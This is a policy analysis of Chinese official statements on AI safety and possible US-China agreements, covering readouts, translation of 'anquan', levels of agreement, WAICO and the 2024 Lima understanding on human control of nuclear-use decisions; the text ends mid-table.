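# Chinese statements on AI safety cooperation with the United States and the feasibility of an agreement

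## Who speaks for China on AI, and what kinds of agreement are in question

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in China and the United States. The two governments have talked on and off about the dangers of the technology since 2023. In that time, Chinese leaders, diplomats and scholars have repeatedly said that people must keep AI under control and that the two countries should cooperate to do so. Specialists disagree about whether this could lead to an agreement.

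Xi Jinping and Donald Trump did not sound close to an agreement on AI on 19 November 2026, when both were in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific-rim economies. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump their countries should coordinate "to guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence" and keep AI under human control. Earlier that day Trump had told the assembled leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that Washington would oppose anything meant "to control and stifle SI" (short for "super intelligence", his name for AI in general). Reports differ on what kind of regulation he said he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which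 draws on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", while *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's Anadolu agency, has "globalist regulation". The difference matters because opposing only globalist regulation could still leave room for a deal between the two countries, whereas opposing all robust regulation would leave Trump little to discuss with Beijing.

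Xi seemed to be offering what Trump had just refused. How far apart they really were depends on how much weight Xi's sentence carries and the kind of agreement in question.

### Whose words count

Many foreign readers of Chinese statements rank them by the authority of the office that issues them, using a scheme by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains the scheme. Speeches by top leaders and statements by ministry spokespeople are authoritative, and so are editorials in the *People's Daily*, because the newspaper represents the Communist Party's Central Committee. Commentaries under a collective pen name such as "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China", rank lower, and articles that scholars publish under their own names rank lower still. The table applies the same principle to AI.

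| Speaker | Role | What a statement commits the state to |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee | Decide all major policy | A direction that every lower body must follow, usually without dates or means |
| State Council, the cabinet under the premier | Issues regulations and national plans | Rules for ministries and companies inside China; little towards other countries |
| Foreign Ministry | Speaks for the state abroad | The official position of the day; it can confirm what the leaders have agreed but cannot make a major agreement alone |
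| Commerce Ministry | Runs China's export licensing and takes part in trade talks | Decisions on trade in technology; nothing on how companies test their models |
| State media | Publish the Party's line, with wide differences between outlets | Approval of a line, at most |
| State-linked institutes | Advise officials and meet foreign experts | Nothing, though their ideas may reach policy |
| Individual academics | Write under their own names | Nothing; they show what the authorities allow people to argue |

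Xi, in the first row, has far more authority than the speakers in the other rows. He is General Secretary of the Communist Party as well as president, and China Focus explains that the General Secretary has the final say in every policy area, including foreign policy. His foreign policy statements set strategy. He sits on the Standing Committee, the top seven members of the 24-member Politburo that took office in 2022. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* ranks the other 17 members one level lower. The premier matters much less in foreign policy, and observers thought that Li Keqiang, who held the post until 2023, had little influence on it. So Xi's sentence in Shenzhen does commit the Chinese state to something. An official who contradicted it in public would be in trouble, though one who did nothing about it for a year might not be.

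The Commerce Ministry is on this list because of how the two governments have organised their talks. In Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), four Shanghai-based researchers cite a Reuters report that trade negotiators on both sides now do most of the coordinating on AI. The researchers therefore expected the dialogue to lean towards export controls, meaning US restrictions on selling China advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and some AI models.

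The people in these offices also don't all want the same thing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on US-China technology relations, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters" in the Chinese bureaucracy. A statement from one ministry may reflect which camp has more influence at the time.

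Foreign newspapers often quote sources at the bottom of the scale because they are quicker and louder. The usual one is the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the *People's Daily* but, in Miller's judgment, does not speak for it. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* describes a visit to Beijing by Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state. The *Global Times* attacked her while a vice foreign minister, Cui Tiankai, spoke mildly, and Cui was the better guide to what the leadership thought. Low-ranking sources are still useful because, as the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project, they show the limits of acceptable policy debate. For example, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that an expert at a leading national security think tank had warned that humans could lose control of AI. The warning commits nobody to anything,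 but it shows that the subject is open for discussion. Miller's scheme is also limited here because it covers foreign policy towards the United States, and AI is as much a domestic matter as a foreign one.

Rank also determines what a meeting can achieve. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks that include both officials and private experts Track 1.5, and talks between private experts only Track 2. Only Track 1 can produce a commitment. The other two let people try out ideas that no official could yet put forward. On the Chinese side, the "private" experts in Track 2 meetings often work for institutes that answer to a ministry.

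### Readouts and the word *anquan*

Most of what outsiders know about exchanges between the leaders comes from readouts, the summaries that each government writes and publishes after a meeting. The two sides' readouts often differ. After Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2023, the White House wrote that both leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese version vaguer.

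The two sides' accounts differed more substantially in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents had agreed on a new line of communication. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. It does not mention a channel. This omission does not prove that China rejected one, but the readout provides no basis for holding Beijing to it.

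In a readout, "the two sides agreed" marks a joint commitment, at least according to the government that wrote the text, while "said" or "stressed" marks one leader's wish. The Chinese-language readout from Shenzhen, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the two governments' name for the relationship they want. The sentence on AI appears separately, among Xi's own remarks, and its verb is "should". The readout also reports that Trump called for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence, a remark missing from Xinhua's English version.

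Xi's sentence is also hard to translate because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". He calls on the two countries to guard against AI *anquan* risks (防范人工智能安全风险). Xinhua translated this as "safety risks", while *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) has "security risks". If Xi meant safety, he was asking Trump to help prevent accidents, including loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. If he meant security, he was asking for help against people who would use AI to attack the state, such as hackers and terrorists.

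The official translation favours "safety", as does the rest of the sentence, which is about human control. But officials in Beijing also use *anquan* to mean "security". In September 2026 China's minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI. One was the threat to the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. An American negotiator who agrees to work on "AI *anquan*" may find that the Chinese counterpart wants to discuss online content that undermines the Party.

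### Cheap talk and costly signals

Even a statement from the highest authority can reveal little about what the speaker will do. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so sincere and insincere speakers could equally well make it. A government might call for human control of AI because it fears losing control, because it only wants to look responsible, or because it hopes to slow down a rival. The Chinese Foreign Ministry is an authoritative speaker, but it committed itself to nothing when it said that it "attaches importance" to the term "super intelligence", which Trump had begun using in September 2026 (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

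A costly signal is an act that would be a sacrifice for someone who did not mean what they said. Holding back a profitable AI model until it passed a safety test would be one, and so would letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The clearest Chinese example in 2026 concerns technological self-reliance rather than AI safety. The Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and Chinese AI firms wanted it because they were short of computing power. Yet as of May, several of DigiChina's contributors wrote, Beijing was holding up the purchases, in part from fear of depending on American technology. Keeping useful chips from Chinese companies hurts them, so the delay is good evidence that Chinese leaders mean what they say about self-reliance. The question for AI safety is whether they have done anything comparable.

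A statement that commits the speaker to nothing can still be useful. When two parties want the same outcome, neither gains by lying about it, so talk alone can help them coordinate. When their interests conflict, the listener has reason to discount what the speaker says. How informative Xi's sentence is therefore depends on how much Chinese and American interests in AI safety overlap, which is disputed.

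### Five rungs of agreement

People who call a US-China agreement on AI impossible and people who think one has already begun are often talking about different kinds of agreement. It helps to sort the possible agreements into five levels, from least to most demanding.

The least demanding kind of agreement is a shared declaration, in which both governments state the same principle but promise nothing that anyone could check. This is feasible because they have already done it. In November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and the Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial.

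A regular dialogue requires more, including officials' time, some candour, and a willingness to keep meeting when relations worsen. Starting one has proved easier than sustaining it. Officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, but the second did not follow as planned after Trump returned to office, according to the Fudan researchers. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, confirmed in May 2026 that the presidents had agreed to talks between the governments. By late September one session had taken place, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), but the dialogue is not yet regular.

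The third rung is a notification mechanism, an agreed channel by which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. The Fudan researchers say officials might want one because, as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments find it harder to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack, and may guess wrong in a crisis. The channel that CBS News reported in September would be on this rung. The two sides would have to agree on which incidents count and who receives the warnings. One of them would then have to admit to a rival, at a bad moment, that something had gone wrong. The two governments could feasibly announce such a channel, but it is much less certain that either would use it.

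The next kind of agreement is a mutual ban on particular uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons or attacking the other country's power grid. It would be binding, with each side accepting limits in return for the other's and facing consequences for breaking them. The 2024 declaration is not binding in this sense, because the two presidents affirmed a need but accepted no penalty. A ban is more feasible when neither military wants the prohibited use, since both sides give up little and neither has much reason to cheat. If the use is valuable and either side could hide it in ordinary military software, a ban would require some way of checking or more trust than the two governments have.

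The most ambitious kind of agreement would cap how powerful the two countries' AI systems may become, or how much computing power companies may use to train them, and let each country verify the other's compliance. Neither government was seeking this in late 2026. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest he did not want such limits, and Rao reported that Beijing had turned down American calls to slow development. A Brookings Institution analysis that the Fudan researchers cite recommends incident notification and crisis communication even if both countries refuse hard limits on what AI can do. The two governments could still agree on those measures without agreeing on limits.

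The prospects for the top rung also depend on who is ahead, because a country in the lead gives up more by stopping. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Stanford's AI Index, as the Fudan researchers report it, put the American lead at only 2.7% in March, but that figure compares leading models on a single measure, and the top American companies have stronger systems that they have not released to the public. One of these is Anthropic's Mythos, which has formidable hacking abilities. When Anthropic gave only a limited group access to it, Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. By May, Lee writes in DigiChina's forum, they had begun to worry that American firms could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real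 incentive to back a protocol on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication, even as it pushes ahead with its own AI agents.

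## What the Chinese government has said about AI safety and cooperation

When Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to help keep AI under human control, he used language that Chinese officials had been developing since 2017. Over those nine years, more senior people adopted it and began to speak openly about losing control of AI, but the conditions they attached barely changed.

### From an industrial plan to the Security Council, 2017 to 2023

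The State Council issued the earliest of the main texts, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, in July 2017. It wrote the plan for ministries and provincial governments, mainly to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). It called for international cooperation on AI law and for research on problems that all countries would share, including "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which roughly means machines departing from their makers' purposes.

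The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats this plan as the start of China's willingness to engage on global AI governance. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging quotations. It is selective, but useful for the statements of 2023 and 2025. Including the 2017 plan seems generous, since a few lines late in a plan for winning a technology race hardly amount to an offer to cooperate.

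Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, gave a much plainer warning on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. He said the world had to keep the technology from "turning into a runaway wild horse". He asked for mechanisms to warn of risks and respond to them, and for testing throughout an AI system's life, so that people could always "press the stop button at critical moments". This was more concrete than much of what came later, because engineers can test whether a stop button works. Zhang did not say who should do the testing. He also complained about developed countries that form exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology, a passage that MIRI leaves out.

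Three months later, on 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, at a forum for countries that take part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure scheme. Most of the guests came from developing countries. In the Initiative, whose text the Foreign Ministry published, China asked AI developers to keep their systems always under human control and supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about a new international institution to govern AI. China also claimed an equal right for every country to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before Xi spoke.

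Later Chinese texts repeatedly refer to the Initiative. In November 2025, China submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology as its contribution to a discussion of AI (China 2025). In the opening lines, China describes risks that are "difficult to foresee" (难以预知) and calls on all countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重).

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a text it had not written. Governments issued the declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. MIRI gives the number of signatories as thirty, but the list attached to the declaration has 28 countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that some could come from unintended problems of control. The United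 States also signed, and the declaration is the only one of the main texts that both governments endorsed. It does not include China's complaint about technology barriers, so Beijing can evidently sign a safety text without that complaint, at least when the text is not binding.

### The leaders take up the subject, 2025 and 2026

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier on the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office. He said that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an expression for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted all countries to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations. Ding's concern that governments might act recklessly in a hurry to get AI systems first is closer to the problem a US-China agreement would have to solve than Zhang's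 concern about what the systems themselves might do.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi still talked mostly about growth. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he called for self-reliance, practical applications and a nationwide mobilisation of resources. He mentioned safety when he said he wanted AI to develop in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

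In July 2025 Li Qiang, the premier, addressed the World AI Conference, an annual industry gathering in Shanghai. He asked for a global governance framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible" and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. The government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. Much of the plan is about AI development. The English text in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes clean power, data centres, a common standard for computing power, an international open-source community and help for developing countries. Safety is the tenth of thirteen points. Under that point, the government asked for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", the grading of AI systems by risk, and the sharing of information about threats between countries. This sharing could be the beginning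 of a notification mechanism, but the plan is vague about who would tell whom.

Xi attended the conference in person on 17 July 2026, for the first time according to the German broadcaster DW. His audience included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. In his speech, published in full as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to innovate openly, keep AI "secure and controllable", respect each other's cultures and build a system of global governance. To keep AI secure and controllable, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end, he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

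In 2023, a Chinese ambassador told foreigners that control of AI might fail. In 2026, Xi Jinping said so himself in his main international speech on AI. Xinhua's Chinese text of the speech is a little stronger than the English because in it Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控).

The change is real but limited. Xi's Initiative had already called for human control in 2023, and the 2026 speech added an open acknowledgement that people might lose it, in one clause of a long speech. The Foreign Ministry's summary from the same day, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the call for human control but leaves out the clause on losing it. Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, also left out that clause when he went through the speech point by point at a UN-attended meeting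 in Xi'an five weeks later. These omissions are weak evidence, but officials would probably have repeated the clause if they had regarded loss of control as the speech's main message.

The official English also makes Xi sound more worried about safety than he does in Chinese. In English, he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, he says that China always gives development and *anquan* equal weight, the same phrase as in the 2023 Initiative. He also repeats the State Council's 2017 formula, 安全、可靠、可控, this time translated as "safe, secure and controllable". Like Zhang, he uses the image of a horse, but instead of one about to bolt, he describes a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

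### Human control and "overstretched" security

On AI risk, Xi asks governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence, he asks them to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to stop placing one country's security above that of others. MIRI quotes the first sentence but not the second.

That second sentence is mainly about American export controls. Washington justifies these by arguing that advanced chips could strengthen the Chinese military. Beijing replies that the United States has stretched the idea of national security to cover ordinary commerce so that it can keep a rival behind. The Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes Xi's remark as a longstanding Chinese complaint and connects it with the American-led restrictions that have cut China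 off from some of the most advanced technology.

Xi named neither the United States nor chips at that point in the speech, but a *People's Daily* commentary signed Zhong Sheng had named both six weeks earlier. The commentary, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), blames "some in the United States" for treating AI as a contest that only one side can win, and lists chip export restrictions, investment controls and rules on cloud computing as obstacles to cooperation.

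It is harder to say whether the complaint is a condition. The official translation joins the two sentences with "in the meantime", and the Chinese word, 同时, means "at the same time". Xi presented the two demands as parts of one position. He did not say that China would keep AI under human control only if the United States relaxed its export controls, and it would be strange if he had, since China wants to control its own AI anyway. An American negotiator could reasonably take the second demand as a hint about what China wants in return for cooperation. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, already read the *People's Daily* commentary that way in *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), though others dispute how firmly Beijing links chips to safety talks.

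The objection to overstretching could also apply to genuine safety measures. Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into power grids, and the US government forbids it to sell access abroad. Americans might see the ban as an ordinary precaution, but under Xi's principle it could look like one country putting its own security above everyone else's, particularly if American agencies kept using the model. The two governments would need an agreed way to tell a safety restriction from a commercial one, and China does not suggest one in its texts.

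### The standing conditions

The table compares Xi's 2023 Initiative with his 2026 speech and the *People's Daily* commentary. Xi addressed the Initiative and the speech to the world, while the commentary is directed at the United States.

| Demand | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | *People's Daily* commentary, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN as the venue | Discuss a new international institution within the UN framework | "Recognize the important role of the United Nations" | Mentions only that the two countries co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions |
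| Equal access to technology | Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI | Open source, training for developing countries, no "new historical injustice" | China will defend its "right to development" |
| Development beside safety | Equal weight for both | Equal weight for both, in the Chinese text | Joint progress on "AI development and governance" |
| No barriers in the name of security | Against monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | Against "overstretching" national security | Against chip, investment and cloud computing restrictions |
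| Human control | Developers must ensure it | Governments must ensure it and guard against losing it | Absent |

China's first demand, that AI be governed mainly through the UN, is awkward for any deal with Washington. Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, called the UN "the main channel for global AI governance" and wanted developing countries to have a larger say there. China has reasons to prefer the UN. It has many friends among the members, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus its resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capabilities. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, so his administration will almost certainly refuse a Chinese offer to write rules at the UN, and China risks little by making it. China has also agreed to a two-way dialogue with Washington, so its preference for the UN does not rule out bilateral talks.

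China's most specific promises have been about equal access to AI. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. These are the only numerical promises in the speech, and none is about preventing accidents or loss of control in powerful AI systems. Sun had similar priorities in August, when he asked countries to protect supply chains and "break resource bottlenecks", which for AI developers would include chip shortages, and warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI.

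Sun says development and security are "like the two wings of a bird". This can mean that safety helps AI spread, because people will not use AI they do not trust. It can also justify refusing any safety rule that would slow Chinese companies down, which fits Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow development. The phrase is vague enough that an official could use it to defend a strict rule and later a lax one.

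The last column of the table differs most from the others. Chinese officials talk about human control when they address the whole world, but the *People's Daily* commentary addressed to Americans is mainly about business. Its examples of successful cooperation include an "AI cloud super factory" launched by Nvidia and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, and it reports that a Fox News host in Beijing bought grilled sausages from a robotic kiosk. It mentions the risks of AI in only part of one sentence. In *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, a *South China Morning Post* article, Tian (2026) nevertheless considered the commentary one of Beijing's clearest accounts so far of where AI fits into relations with the United States.

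If Tian is right, Beijing sees AI in that relationship largely as a matter of markets and access to technology, with safety as one topic among several. Foreign Ministry statements support this reading. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told journalists in May that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote the technology's development. The tone had soured by late June, when People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry despite what the two presidents had agreed. The exception to this emphasis on markets and technology is Xi, who has mentioned human control when speaking to American presidents in person.

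### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The body that Li proposed in 2025 became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026, the government was speeding up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech.

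Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement at the ceremony, though some accounts say 28. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the figure as 29. This matches the list of members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. The lower figure may come from incomplete breakdowns. For example, AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names six countries and adds ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, which makes 28 because it leaves out Nicaragua.

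Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 37 members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 by November. China became the first member to ratify the agreement that month, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). WAICO was not yet fully operating.

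The United States did not join WAICO, nor did Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. Thailand is also missing from SESEC's list of members, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of the conference. WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but China is the only member whose companies build AI systems close to the most advanced. Ng and Chan quote George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure the supply chains behind AI. Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India have joined Pax Silica, and none of them is on SESEC's list.

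The Foreign Ministry says WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction", the phrase Xi had used with the Politburo in April 2025. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technology among WAICO's objectives, alongside safe and ethical AI. SESEC describes three priorities for WAICO, all of which would help AI spread: training people and carrying out joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN.

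Safety is therefore among WAICO's aims, but the organisation has no evident means of enforcing it. A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Neither the Foreign Ministry nor SESEC mentions any power to test AI models, inspect data centres or punish a member that breaks a rule. The Council can set up working groups, so it could start one on loss of control. It can also give non-members observer status, which would let American officials attend without the United States joining. But without the United States as a member, the organisation could not limit what the leading American companies build. It might do more for safety in countries that buy Chinese AI, if it spreads strict standards. SESEC regards it as an open question whether members will simply adopt Chinese-led standards.

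### What no text offers

China does not offer in any of the main texts to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory or data centre. It also does not propose a limit on the computing power companies may use to train a model, a level of ability at which they would have to stop, or a penalty for exceeding either. The Chinese government asks for frameworks, consensus and rules "at an early date", and leaves their content for later. This is partly normal diplomacy, since governments rarely publish their concessions before negotiations start, but it means nobody can infer from these texts what limits China would accept.

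China made its most detailed requests in the Chair's Statement it issued at the 2026 conference. Xinhua published the statement in Chinese alongside Xi's speech. A chair's statement is the host's summary and does not bind the guests. China calls on the world's leading AI companies to be prudent in their research, fit their models with the necessary guardrails and deploy the most advanced ones safely. This request would apply mainly to American companies, since most of the leading ones are American. China also wants developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to define what an agent may decide and to make its actions traceable.

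The statement also calls for international mechanisms for crisis management and emergency response. In a US-China agreement, these might become the notification mechanism the two governments have discussed. But the proposal comes in a paragraph about terrorists, extremists and organised crime, and it does not mention a Chinese or American AI system going wrong by itself.

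## The 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons decisions

The most specific statement about AI that a Chinese and an American president have affirmed together is one sentence on nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where both were attending the APEC summit. They met for 90 minutes, eleven days after Americans elected Trump to succeed Biden. China had never made such a statement, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

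The sentence on nuclear weapons came in a short passage on AI in the White House summary. The two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI and improve its safety, shared the view that it is necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI. Most of the American summary repeated the previous year's. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the two governments' summaries, identifies the nuclear sentence as the one notable development on the American side.

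### What each government published

Beijing's formal readout includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but leaves out most of the surrounding passage in the American one. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both texts. In the Chinese text, the presidents affirm the need for international cooperation and "AI for good and for all" before turning to nuclear weapons. The passage omits AI's risks, safety and military uses. Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), available on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce, has the same omissions.

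*An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published by China's Foreign Ministry the next day, listed all three points among the "common understandings" from the meeting, in nearly the same words as the White House. Reading only the earlier texts could therefore give the mistaken impression that Xi had refused to affirm anything about AI safety.

| Subject | White House readout | Chinese formal readout | Chinese Foreign Ministry overview, a day later |
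|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | The same | The same |
| AI safety | Address risks and "improve AI safety" | Absent | Deal with risks and "make AI safer" |
| Military AI | Consider the risks; develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Consider the risks; adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

The overview came from a ministry spokesperson, so it counts as an authoritative statement on Miller's scale. Beijing therefore endorsed the whole passage, though it left much of the text out of its main summary.

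The two governments' wording on nuclear weapons matches closely. In Han and Yang's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, the presidents affirm that 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control". Neither government's readout mentions AI in that clause, so the reader has to infer from the surrounding text that the alternative to human control is machines. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a brief news item, makes the contrast explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

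### From refusal to acceptance

Biden and Xi had agreed to AI talks a year earlier, in Woodside, California. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) describes a US push at the time for international norms on military AI, and early signs that China might renounce AI command of nuclear weapons. Neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout explicitly linked the new talks to nuclear weapons.

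Earlier in 2024, China had appeared unwilling to reach such an understanding. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. The following month Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the US National Security Council, told a conference that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that all countries should sign up to this. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said China did not agree. The newspaper paraphrases this remark, so it is unclear whether the Chinese delegation objected to the principle or only to endorsing an American policy.

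Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful at the same conference. He said Beijing was reluctant to discuss anything that implied a limit on its growing nuclear arsenal, but might talk about other nuclear questions, including AI.

Relations over nuclear weapons then got worse. In July China called off an arms-control meeting because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, according to heise online's *USA and China*. In September nearly 100 countries attended a summit in Seoul on the military uses of AI. The summit adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for "human control and involvement" in actions concerning nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, as AFP reported in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

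Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the sentence. After the meeting, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

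The wording may partly explain why Xi accepted the Lima sentence. It covers a single decision, whereas the Seoul text covered a range of actions concerning nuclear weapons. Sullivan also classed it as nuclear risk reduction, which is about avoiding mistakes, rather than arms control, which is about how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. Xi could therefore accept it without discussing the size of his arsenal, much as Campbell had predicted. Xi may also have wanted to settle something with Biden before Trump returned, but that is guesswork.

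Xi does not appear to have asked for a concession on computer chips in return. He did complain about export controls at the same meeting, telling Biden that "small yard, high fences", the American policy of strictly protecting a small number of technologies, was no way for a major country to behave. Biden defended the policy, and Sullivan said he would urge Trump's team to continue it. China affirmed a safety principle despite its complaint about technology barriers, as it had at Bletchley Park a year earlier.

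Sullivan acknowledged that little would change in practice, telling reporters that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he said, and human control of nuclear weapons was a good place because the proposition was straightforward.

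### What the sentence covers

When a country believes it is under nuclear attack, the decision to fire is only one of roughly five steps in a launch. Satellites and radars detect something that may be a missile. Analysts assess whether it is an attack, and how large. Planners give the country's leader a set of possible responses. The leader decides. The order then goes to the crews, who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

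Specialists call the equipment and procedures behind these steps nuclear command, control and communications. AI could be used in any of the steps, but the Lima sentence clearly covers only the leader's decision. The last column of the table applies a broader formula used by the United States, Britain and France. It requires human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

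| Step | What an AI system could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? | Does the wider formula cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor warning | Pick out possible missiles in satellite and radar data | No | Yes, where it is critical to informing the decision |
| Threat assessment | Judge whether the attack is real, and how large | No | Yes |
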